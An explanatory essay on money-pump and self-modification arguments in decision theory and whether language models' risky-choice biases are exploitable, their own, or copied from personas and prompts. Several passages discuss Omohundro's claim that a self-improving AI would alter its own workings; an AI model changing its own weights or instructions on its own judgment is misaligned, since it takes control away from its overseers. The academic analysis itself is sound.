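# What money-pump and self-modification arguments require of a language model's biases

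## The two arguments and the biases they are applied to

Money-pump arguments and self-modification arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. A money-pump argument aims to show that certain inconsistent preferences are irrational, because an agent that has them will accept a series of trades in which it loses something and gains nothing. A self-modification argument predicts that an agent that can foresee these losses and change its own workings will change them until its preferences are consistent.

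Both arguments are awkward to apply to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found some humanlike biases in how five models made risky choices, but the biases changed with the wording of the scenario and vanished when Payne put the choices in purely mathematical form. Language models learn to produce choices by predicting text that people wrote, so a biased answer may copy a human habit without reflecting a preference in the model.

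### Preferences, gambles and expected utility

An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks the first above the second. A gamble, which philosophers also call a lottery or a prospect, is an option with one or more possible outcomes and a probability for each. A sure payment counts as a gamble with a single outcome.

Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent ranks one gamble above another exactly when the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities is higher. The utility u(o) is a number for how much the agent values outcome o. If a gamble has outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …. The agent doesn't have to calculate this average, as long as it chooses as though it had.

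An agent's utility need not rise in proportion to money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares a sure £100 with a 20% chance of £1,000, which is worth £200 on average. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The gamble's expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 from the sure payment, so the agent takes the £100. Economists call this risk aversion and model it with a utility function in which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

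In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit the formula if they satisfy a short list of axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that nothing could offset even a tiny chance of them.

The remaining axiom, independence, matters most for what follows. Under independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two an agent prefers. For example, suppose someone prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket, and a coin toss will give them a ticket on heads and nothing on tails. They should still prefer the train ticket as the prize for heads, because the result on tails is the same either way and gives them no reason to reverse their ranking.

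### The money pump and the self-modification argument

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, opens with a professor comparing three contracts. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the $500 loss of pay. But the $1,000 difference between the full and assistant posts outweighs rank, so the professor also prefers the assistant post to the full one. These preferences form a cycle and so violate transitivity.

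Suppose a dean charges one dollar per swap (the dean in the book takes twenty). The professor starts with the full professorship and pays a dollar to exchange it for the assistant post, a second dollar to exchange that for the associate post, and a third to get the full professorship back. The professor now has the original contract and three dollars less, and the dean can start over. By refusing every swap, the professor would have kept both the contract and the three dollars.

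That is a money pump, a series of offers that the chooser's own preferences lead it to accept, and that leaves it worse off for certain than another available course would. A choice point is a moment when the chooser must accept or refuse an offer. The preferences must be strong enough that a dollar does not outweigh them. The chooser must also know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone with better information isn't necessarily irrational. A professor who looks ahead can stop this pump by refusing the second swap, but other arrangements of the offers also work against choosers who look ahead.

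The classic self-modification argument comes from a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources without a benefit that, by its own values, makes up for the loss. He argues that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving system that inspects its own design will consider every possible weakness. He concludes that such a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, if doing so does not take too many resources, and that in the limit it will behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

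Omohundro based this on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which leaves a gap in the argument. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the theorem only links the axioms to the formula and doesn't mention exploitation. Showing that breaking an axiom exposes an agent to a sure loss requires a separate money-pump argument for that axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives one each for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. So the self-modification argument depends on the money-pump argument, and also on a claim about motive that no money pump can prove.

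### How a language model answers a choice question

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Goldstein's example in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* is the opening "long explanations of AI are", after which a model might give probability 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". The software around the network then either takes the most likely token every time (greedy selection) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text, runs the network again, and repeats until the answer is complete.

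A model chooses between gambles through the same steps. Suppose a prompt describes two gambles and asks for a letter, and the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B". Greedy selection returns A on every run, while sampling returns it on about seven runs in ten. Many recent models generate reasoning before the letter. That reasoning becomes part of the input, so it can change the probability of each letter.

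The selection step can create a cycle by itself. In one of Goldstein's examples, the token probabilities match a spread over rankings of three actions X, Y and Z: 0.4 on X-Y-Z, and 0.2 each on Y-Z-X, Z-X-Y and Z-Y-X. Asked about X and Y alone, the model gives X a probability of 0.6, the total weight of the rankings that put X above Y. It also gives 0.6 to Y over Z and to Z over X. Greedy selection then picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although every ranking in the mixture is transitive. Goldstein constructed these numbers and did not measure them in a model. The cycle also disappears if any single ranking has more than half the weight, because greedy selection then follows that ranking on every pair.

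A model's context is the text it receives when it answers, including instructions and the conversation so far. Two separate calls to a model use the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, but the second call has no record of the first unless someone includes it in the context. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes its main programming interface as stateless, which means the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request, apart from a trial feature that stores a conversation for a short time. The developer may also write earlier replies that Claude never gave. So unlike the professor in the dean's office, who remembers having paid, a model that receives a trader's three offers in three separate calls has no record of the earlier offers unless someone supplies it.

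Context also affects which character's choice the model produces. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the network learns in pre-training to predict text of all kinds, and to do that well it has to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear there. In post-training, developers refine one of those characters by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". A persona is the character that a model plays in a context, whether the default assistant or one that a prompt sets up, such as a nervous first-time investor. Marks, Lindsey and Olah find the account useful but are unsure how complete it is, and in particular whether the network has any agency apart from the persona.

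An imitated bias is a biased pattern of choice that a model produces because it reproduces how people, or a described person, choose. If a model playing a nervous investor refuses a good bet, for example, it may just have predicted the character well. A standing disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way that holds across choice points, wordings and contexts, whatever its origin. One bias can be both, because a habit absorbed from human text might appear in every context tested.

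### Four gambles

The standard example of an independence violation comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In 1979 they published prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk. Their example uses four gambles, each of which pays nothing if it fails. The chooser picks between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance | Average payment |
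|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | 100% | $3,000 |
| B | $4,000 | 80% | $3,200 |
| C | $3,000 | 25% | $750 |
| D | $4,000 | 20% | $800 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. The sure $3,000 seems too good to risk, but 20% and 25% seem like similar odds, so people choose the larger prize. C is a 25% chance of receiving A, and D is a 25% chance of receiving B, because a quarter of 80% is 20%. The second choice is therefore the same as the first, with a 75% chance of nothing added to each option. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

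The algebra gives the same result. If the utility of nothing is 0, of $4,000 is 1 and of $3,000 is u, an expected-utility maximiser chooses A over B only if u is greater than 0.8. It chooses D over C only if 0.25u is less than 0.20, which means u is less than 0.8, so no value of u allows both choices. Economists call choosing A and D the common-ratio effect, because the step from the first pair to the second multiplies both chances of winning by the same number.

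Risk aversion alone does not violate independence. If u is 0.9 for an agent, so that the last thousand dollars adds little, then A is worth 0.9 against 0.8 for B, and C is worth 0.225 against 0.20 for D. The agent chooses A and C, giving up $200 of average payment in the first pair and $50 in the second. An agent that cares only about average payment chooses B and D. Both patterns fit the theory, and only the mixed patterns, A with D or B with C, violate independence. A language model that takes the sure thing when offered only A and B has therefore shown no inconsistency.

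Defenders of the A-and-D pattern sometimes reply that the table leaves out frustration, a point *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes about a closely related puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone who turns down a sure payment and ends up with nothing may feel more frustrated than someone who loses a long shot. If so, "nothing" is a worse outcome under B than under D, and the contradiction disappears. But enough relabelling of this kind can make any series of choices consistent, so *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as different only where rationality permits a preference between them. For a language model, the reply would also require some fact about the system that plays the role of frustration, and a regretful sentence in its output is weak evidence of one.

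Researchers dispute how common the pattern is among people, partly because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose someone with a settled expected-utility ranking makes random errors, more of them when two options are close in utility. Cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the utility gap to a quarter. Under a standard (logistic) model of error, someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time would choose C over D only about 59% of the time, and a careless test would report a bias. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore defend a stricter test, which counts a violation only when the majority choice switches from A to D. An earlier survey found that 78% of 143 experiments were consistent with the pattern. Under the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse.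 In a newer set of experiments, which went beyond the usual range of prizes and probabilities, the pattern and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases.

Sampling makes a language model's answers noisy too, so the same caution applies. If the model answers A to the first question on 80% of runs and C to the second on 59%, its majority answers are still A and C, and greedy selection would return them. The relevant finding would be a model that mostly answers A to the first question and D to the second.

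### What to ask of a bias

Once someone has found such a pattern in a model, four questions about it remain open.

1. Can anyone exploit it? *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports findings that language models are open to money pumps, and also that later generations depart less from rational choice. A pump against the A-and-D pattern needs more than two inconsistent answers, because the pattern has to persist through a sequence of offers.
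2. Who loses? The professor paid the dean out of the professor's own pocket. A language model that buys and sells usually does so for a principal, the person or organisation for whom the system acts and whose money it spends.
3. Would the system change itself? It would need a reason to treat the loss as its own and some way to alter its weights or instructions. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, makes the further point that an agent which others could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, and then has only a weak reason to change.
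4. Would training change it? Developers adjust a model's weights whether or not the model has any motive to adjust them. A bias could disappear in training without any self-modification, or survive because nothing in the training penalised it.

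## What a money pump needs from the chooser

Suppose a chooser prefers A, a sure $3,000, to B, an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers D, a 25% chance of B, to C, a 25% chance of A. This chooser can lose money over two swaps. A trader can settle C and D with a single event, such as drawing a heart from a full deck. If the card is a heart, C becomes A and D becomes B. Otherwise, both are worthless.

Suppose the chooser holds C. Before the draw, the trader offers D for C plus $10, and the chooser accepts because it prefers D by more than $10. If the card is not a heart, the chooser wins nothing and has lost $10. If the card is a heart, the chooser holds B, and the trader offers A for B plus another $10. The chooser prefers A, so it accepts again. It ends up with the $3,000 that C would have given it, less $20.

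Compared with keeping C, the chooser loses $20 on a heart and $10 otherwise, an expected loss of 0.25 × $20 + 0.75 × $10 = $12.50. The trader risks nothing, because the C taken in the first swap has become the A that the trader gives back in the second to recover B.

### A chooser that looks ahead

These two swaps take money from a naive chooser, which ignores its own later choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. It predicts that on a heart it will pay to turn B back into A, so the first swap would only give it C again, minus the fees. It therefore keeps C and pays no fees.

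*Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes a different arrangement that works on sophisticated choosers. The chooser starts with D and knows that on a heart the trader will offer to exchange B for A at no charge. Before the draw, the trader offers, for $10, to cancel that exchange, so that the chooser would have to keep B.

The chooser reasons backwards. If it leaves the later exchange open, it will exchange B for A if a heart comes up, so it really holds a 25% chance of A, which is C. If it pays, it holds D less $10. It prefers D to C by more than $10, so it pays. But it could have had D for nothing by refusing to pay and then keeping B. Whatever card comes up, it is $10 worse off than if it had done that.

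Only the combination of A with D leads to this payment, as working through the four possible patterns shows.

| Preferences | Takes on a heart | What D amounts to if the exchange stays open | Pays $10 to cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, C over D | A | C | No, because it prefers C to D |
| B over A, D over C | B | D | No, because it will keep B anyway |
| A over B, D over C | A | C | Yes |
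| B over A, C over D | B | D | No, but a mirror-image pump starting from C catches it |

The chooser also pays at the first choice point, and paying ends the series. Gustafsson's argument therefore avoids a difficulty with reasoning backwards from the last choice, which often requires a chooser to trust that it will choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally. Here the chooser only has to predict what it would do at a point it could reach without making a mistake.

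The economist Maurice Allais's original puzzle needs a longer pump. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences don't show how they would rank the sure million against a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, so a trader can't tell what they would do if offered that exchange. In Gustafsson's solution, the trader tosses a coin to select one of the two pairs, gives the chooser the option it likes less from that pair, and offers to swap it for the other for a fee. Before the toss, the chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, whether or not the chooser would swap, so paying the fees doesn't improve them. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would pay the fees anyway, and pays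 a smaller fee at the start to avoid the offers.

So the questions a researcher asks a language model affect which pump its answers could support. A researcher who has found that the model chooses A over B and D over C can use the short version. One who has asked only Allais's questions needs the longer version, and must also assume that the chooser prefers the cheaper of two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes.

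### The assumptions behind the pumps

The short pumps require the chooser to rank A above B when the offer comes, not just when asked about the two gambles in advance. If a naive chooser reaches the heart and now prefers B, it keeps B. It has paid $10 for D, got what it paid for, and may win $4,000. If a sophisticated chooser pays $10 to be bound to B but would have kept B anyway, it has wasted the money because it mispredicted its own choice, not because its preferences are inconsistent.

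Several philosophers have objected that an agent may change its mind partway through a money pump. Gustafsson accepts that this can be perfectly rational, but replies that having to give up preferences to avoid a loss hardly vindicates them. This reply works for an agent that revises its preferences because it sees the loss coming. It is less convincing for a language model whose ranking shifts because the second offer mentions a drawn card, a ticket already held and a fee, none of which appeared in the original question. Such a model may never have had the single ranking that the argument assumes it has.

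Decision-tree separability is the assumption that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the chooser can still reach from there. Once the card is a heart, the chooser can reach only A and B, so the other three suits and any plans it made before the draw no longer matter. Without separability, the chooser might refuse A because it had planned to, and then it would not need to pay for the binding.

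*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, reads separability as a requirement that the agent have no memory. That is a little too strong, because an agent may remember everything that happened and still hold that the past gives it no reason to choose one way or the other. If the developer leaves the earlier offers out of a language model's context, the model cannot take them into account, so its choice satisfies separability whatever the right theory of rationality is. If the context includes them, the model may well respond to them, so the trader cannot count on separability.

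The chooser must also be willing to pay something. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one gamble to another prefers it by some margin, however small, so there is always a fee low enough to charge. If D is worth only $3 more than C to the chooser, a $10 fee stops the pump but a $2 fee does not. If the margin is smaller than the smallest coin, the trader can instead charge a small chance of having to pay one coin. The assumption is mild for an agent that really has the preference. But a test that only asks a model to pick C or D doesn't measure how much the model would pay, and a model that picks D every time might still turn down any offer that carries a fee.

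A money pump requires the chooser to carry its holdings from one offer to the next. The ticket it buys in the first swap must be the one it trades in the second, and both fees must come out of the same money. Researchers usually put gambles to language models as separate hypothetical questions, each starting from nothing. In that setting, a model can answer A to one and D to the other a thousand times and no one loses money. To turn those answers into a loss, someone has to record the model's tickets and cash and include its current position in each new offer.

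The remaining assumption is about how to describe the chooser's outcomes. Suppose a heart comes up and the chooser declines A, explaining that it does not want "A, after planning to keep B". If that is a different outcome from plain A, the chooser has not contradicted its ranking of A over B. Under Gustafsson's rule against free relabelling, the two count as different outcomes only if a rational chooser may prefer one to the other.

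The rule allows some history to matter. In an example that Gustafsson takes from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she was indifferent between the children before the toss. Gustafsson says that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. He does not think that merely having made a plan, or once having had a better option, can make the same kind of difference.

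This problem is awkward for language models because the wording of a prompt can affect their choices. If a model takes the sure payment when the gambles are called investments and the risky one when they are called lottery tickets, it either ranks the payments inconsistently or consistently ranks payments together with their labels. The choices alone don't show which. Even the gambles in the pump can be described in two ways, since D is both a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of receiving B. A model that prefers D under the shorter description and C under the longer one would refuse the first swap as soon as the trader explained how the swap worked.

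### Whether a rational chooser can keep to a plan

A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. In the binding version, it plans to hold D and refuse every offer, so it doesn't pay the $10, and if the card is a heart, it turns down A and keeps B. It gets D for free, as it wanted at the start. The difficulty is that it still prefers A to B when it turns down A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six accounts of how a chooser might do this and rejects them all as answers to the argument. On the simplest account, the chooser acts against its preference. Gustafsson considers that plainly irrational if the preference already accounts for everything the chooser cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier has offered a reason to do it anyway, which is that carrying out the plan leaves the chooser better off than it would have been without the plan. In this case, the plan gave the chooser D instead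 of C. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the draw but not afterwards, because the chooser is then deciding between A and B and the plan no longer serves its ends.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes the chooser instead, so that it comes to prefer B or can no longer take A. If it comes to prefer B, it has dropped the preferences under attack, and Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument. If it can no longer take A, it has bound itself in advance, which is a further option that the trader never offered. If someone added that option with a high enough cost attached, the chooser would be back where it started.

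Other defenders make following the plan part of the chooser's preferences. The chooser might have a higher-order wish to be steadfast, or might care about sticking to plans and not being exploited. Gustafsson argues that a wish for steadfastness that outweighs everything else is already part of what the chooser prefers overall, so the two proposals are equivalent. He then asks why having made a plan should matter for its own sake. He sees no reason to follow a plan once the reasons for making it no longer apply. In his view, a chooser who turns down A on a heart because D was available for free earlier is basing the choice on a sunk cost.

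Under the sixth account, the chooser follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help with the four gambles, because the chooser prefers not to follow its plan when a heart comes up.

Much of this case depends on the claim that the chooser is rationally required to act on its preference for A over B when it chooses. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) challenges that claim with a dilemma about ends. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes good means to its ends, so the charge of irrationality depends on which of its attitudes set those ends. Suppose that attitudes to both gambles and money set them. The chooser then has one end before the draw, to get D and not C, and another after a heart is drawn, to get A and not B. It will pay the $10, but this doesn't show that it fails to serve the ends it has at each moment. Now suppose that only attitudes to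 final outcomes set the ends. Paying $10 for nothing is then a clear failure. But the ranking of A over B is now just a view about how to pursue money under uncertainty, and the chooser can put it aside to follow a plan that serves its ends better. The paper concludes that a rational agent can violate independence in either case.

Gustafsson answers a related argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who thinks that the money-pump argument relies on two standards. Under one, the chooser must act on its ranking of the options open to it now. Under the other, it must act on its ranking of the options that were open at the start. Gustafsson sees no problem in accepting both. They never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility, and if an agent's preferences force it to break one of them, then in his view this is the irrationality that the argument was meant to expose. This is a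 good answer for someone who already accepts both standards, but it gives no reason to accept both to someone who is content with one. Neither side has done much to persuade the other on that point.

The wider disagreement is about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole series of them. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou proposes that an agent should not let a series of choices leave it in a worse category of outcome than it could have reached, unless something unexpected happens. Thoma contrasts this proposal with "time slice rationality", the view that all the constraints of rationality apply at a single time. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, arguing that rationality in action is local. It also questions whether an exploitable chooser must be irrational. Sobel describes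 a chooser, George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel thinks can be reasonable. A pump ruins George because he looks ahead. He would be safe if he could be resolute, but Sobel thinks he is in trouble "through no fault of his".

A language model can behave resolutely even if this dispute is unsettled. A developer can write a plan into the context, such as "never exchange B for A", and if the model follows the instruction, the trader gets nothing. Gustafsson's objections concern whether a rational agent would have a reason to keep to such a plan, not whether a machine will keep to it.

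### Why the conclusions are not theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar criticism of writers on AI safety who speak of "coherence theorems". Unlike theorems, which follow from their premises by proof, money-pump arguments rely on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions may be false. Decision theorists generally use the arguments to show that rationality requires satisfying an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety have used them to predict that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy it.

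Thornley's main example is completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two gambles. Imagine someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or taken from the egg's side. Their preferences allow them to trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg less a dollar, but don't force them to. They could follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the egg less a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and that it never requires the agent to act against a preference as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead.

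In a forum exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson replied that the policy is the sixth account of resolute choice under another name. He argued that at the second trade the agent has no reason to rule out the egg less a dollar, because it should not care that it could once have had the whole egg. Whether this is right as a claim about rationality depends on whether separability holds. It is a weaker answer to Thornley's doubt about prediction, since an AI system might follow the policy because its developers trained or instructed it to, whether or not it has a reason to at each trade.

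Thornley's policy does not protect a chooser that prefers A to B and D to C. On a heart, that chooser prefers A to everything it has turned down, so the policy lets it take A, and the pump still works. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, which is true for the versions of independence strong enough to yield expected utility theory. But the binding pump above supports a weaker version, which rules out only the combination of a strict preference for A over B and a strict preference for D over C. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that this pump needs neither completeness nor transitivity. Anyone defending the A-and-D pattern therefore has to dispute separability or one of the other assumptions, because rejecting completeness is not enough.

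### A loss, a fault and a reason to change

People draw three conclusions from a money pump: that a loss occurs, that the loss shows that the chooser is irrational, and that the loss gives the chooser a reason to change. Each conclusion requires something different to persist from one offer to the next.

Very little has to persist for a loss to occur. A short computer script with no preferences, foresight or memory could give up C plus $10 for D whenever it is offered that swap, and B plus $10 for A whenever it is offered that one. Once the script is connected to a bank account and both swaps are run, the account is $20 down if a heart comes up and $10 down otherwise, compared with keeping C. The loss requires a disposition that holds at both choice points, at the prices and in the words the trader uses, and an account that carries the tickets and fees between them. This is enough for the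 naive pump but not for the binding one, because deciding whether to pay to cancel a later offer requires the script to predict its own behaviour, and its two rules contain no such prediction.

The two choices need not come from the same system. If one clerk at a firm swaps C for D and a colleague later swaps B for A, the firm loses just as much. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz set out to construct a harder case, in which a bookmaker exploits a group of agents who share the same goals and starting beliefs but receive different information and decide independently. Several calls to a language model are in a similar position if they trade on one account and each has a different context.

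Randomness in a system's choices quickly reduces its loss, so a trader may be unable to profit from a disposition that appears in most of its answers. A system that accepts the first swap and then keeps B comes out $40 ahead on average, because D pays $50 more than C on average and costs $10. The second swap gives up $200 of average payment plus a $10 fee, but only on a heart, so from the start it costs $52.50 on average. If the system takes the second swap with probability q, the account's average result is 40 − 52.5q dollars, which is a loss of $12.50 when q is 1 and $2 when q is 0.8. When q is below about 0.76, the account gains money at the trader's expense.

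The loss in a money pump shows irrationality only if a single chooser keeps one ranking throughout, knows the series of offers in advance, and has a better plan available. Separability must also hold, and the outcomes must be described in the way the argument requires. The philosopher Brian Hedden has compared an agent's successive choices to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners want different things, while the stages of one agent share their preferences and know what the earlier stages did, so they should be able to coordinate. For a language model, both the shared preferences and the knowledge of earlier choices can be missing. Two calls with different contexts may produce different rankings, and a call without the history has no information about the earlier choice.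 In those cases, the loss looks more like the prisoners' predicament than a fault in one agent.

Philosophers also dispute whether a better plan was open to the chooser. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* reports Teddy Seidenfeld's view that an agent which foresees taking A on a heart never had the option of keeping D for free. Gustafsson concedes that paying the $10 may be sensible at that point, but he objects to the preferences that made it sensible. He counts a plan as available if the chooser could follow it intentionally.

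A more basic doubt is whether exposure to a loss shows that an agent is irrational. Christensen (1996) discusses the parallel argument that inconsistent degrees of belief lead to losing bets. He notes that many people see a non sequitur here, since no clever bookmaker knows their beliefs and can force them to bet. Gustafsson answers that being rational should not depend on luck. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to choose irrationally, then those preferences are irrational whether or not the situation ever arises. The argument therefore does not depend on how many traders there are in the world. But proving that preferences are irrational also does not show how much the agent stands to lose, and Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that consistent preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects.

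Money already paid is gone, so the chooser has a reason to change only if it expects more offers of the same kind and cares about the money it would lose on them. It must also find it easier to change itself than to use another remedy, such as refusing to deal with strangers who sell card bets.

Even a chooser that meets all of these conditions may have a reason to constrain its later behaviour only some of the time. Before the draw, the sophisticated chooser pays $10 to prevent itself from taking A. Once the card is a heart, it prefers A to B, which it has committed itself to taking, and would pay to undo the commitment, even though its rankings of the gambles have not changed. Whether such a chooser would go further and rewrite its own disposition depends partly on when it gets the chance.

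## Whether the bias belongs to the model, the persona or the prompt

A researcher needs answers to two questions to find the A-and-D pattern in a language model. Suppose the first prompt asks the model to play a nervous first-time investor, and it takes a sure $3,000 (A) over an 80% chance of $4,000 (B). The second asks it to play a poker player, and it takes a 20% chance of $4,000 (D) over a 25% chance of $3,000 (C). Together, the two answers violate independence. But if each persona had answered both questions, the investor might have chosen A and C, and the poker player might have chosen B and D. Both patterns fit expected utility theory, so the researcher has found a violation only if the investor and the poker player count as one chooser.

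### Three candidates for the chooser

The chooser could be the network's weights across every context in which they are run. The investor and the poker player are then the same chooser, and any conflict between their rankings is an inconsistency. The chooser could instead be a persona, so that the default assistant is one chooser wherever it appears and the poker player is another. Most narrowly, the chooser could be a single conversation, which lasts only as long as its context.

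Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. In Goldstein's example, the model's preferences over X, Y and Z form a cycle when each question is sent in a separate call. If the questions come in one conversation, the earlier answers are part of the input, and a powerful enough model could make each new answer consistent with them. Goldstein therefore sees no barrier in principle to coherent choice within one context. The agent of the context disappears when a new context replaces the old one, and the next conversation may produce an agent with different preferences, depending on how the model answers the first few questions.

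With the four gambles, a model might happen to answer A first in one conversation and then choose C to match. In another conversation, with the questions in reverse order, it might answer D first and then choose B. Each conversation fits expected utility theory, although the same weights produced both A and D.

Goldstein compares this to a person whose betting dispositions are incoherent, but who bets coherently when they remember their earlier bets. Such a person resembles a resolute chooser. Goldstein leaves open whether the model's first choices in the context give it coherent preferences or only keep its incoherent preferences from taking effect. A trader who made offers within that conversation would see the same choices either way.

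Goldstein connects the agent of the context with a view that Murray Shanahan and colleagues put forward in 2023. As Goldstein describes it, ChatGPT behaves so differently under different prompts that they treat the model as a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts, rather than crediting it with one fixed psychology. This view also allows the persona to be the chooser, because a role can recur. If the poker player ranks the gambles the same way in a thousand conversations, it makes sense to treat it as one chooser, even though no conversation has a record of the others.

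Goldstein also doubts that the weights have biases in the way people do. Psychologists usually explain a human bias as something that distorts particular choices made by a person with fairly stable beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks a language model needs no such explanation, because its token probabilities already account for all its output. That is true, but it doesn't help predict the model's next choice between two gambles. A trader wants to know which of those probabilities stay the same when the prompt changes, and only experiments can show that.

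### Choices copied from the prompt

Some biases come almost entirely from information in the prompt about other people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in 100 separate sessions for each version of a prompt.

Their first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In the prompt, they told the model that the currencies were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. They swapped the currencies in half the sessions. They then asked which the model itself preferred, a sure payment in one of the currencies or a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

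When the sure payment was 10, following the reported preference cost nothing, and the models followed it in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure payment if it came in the favoured currency but not if it came in the other. When the sure payment was 5, following the preference meant giving up half the value of the lottery, and the share fell to 17.0%. The overall effect had a Cohen's d of 0.61, though a later passage of the paper gives 0.82. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The two models did not differ significantly in how much they copied.

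Copying a currency preference may be reasonable, because people who value Tenits more may have a reason that the prompt leaves out. In their second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore changed the report so that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose the 28 Tenits if the currencies were equal, so this choice gives no evidence that people favour Tenits. The models favoured Tenits anyway, with a similar effect size of 0.72. In every session, GPT-4o's written answers included the inference that people preferred the chosen currency.

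The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Each question offered a coin toss that would win $6 or lose some other amount, and the model could accept or refuse. Yechiam and Tarabeih used the answers to estimate a coefficient, λ, which is 1 if losses and gains get equal weight and 2 if a loss counts double. For example, if a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses $5, they estimate λ as the average of 6/4 and 6/5, which is 1.35.

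In the third study, the prompt first described an invented experiment with either 10,583 participants or 43, who were either loss averse or gain seeking. In the gain-seeking version, most participants accepted even a toss that would win or lose $6. In the fourth study, the prompt contained the abstract of one of two real meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of earlier studies. The one by Brown and colleagues reports strong loss aversion in people, and the one by Yechiam and Zeif reports almost none.

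| What the prompt reported | λ in the report | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | – | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | – | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | – | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | – | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract by Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract by Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The number of participants made no significant difference, although a sample of 43 people is much weaker evidence than a sample of 10,583. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many tosses after reading the Yechiam and Zeif abstract as after reading the Brown abstract. For Qwen, the difference was only 9%. When GPT-4o received the full papers, its loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.52 with the Brown paper and 1.08 with the Yechiam and Zeif paper. A third meta-analysis, which reports moderate loss aversion, led to choices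 in between.

Without any paper in the prompt, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, which Yechiam and Tarabeih read as a very minor bias, but it may be no bias at all. A chooser that cares only about average payment would accept a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 and be indifferent to one that wins $6 or loses $6. If it declines the second toss, the method gives it a λ of 1.10, the average of 6/5 and 6/6. So in this experiment nearly all of GPT-4o's loss aversion came from the prompt.

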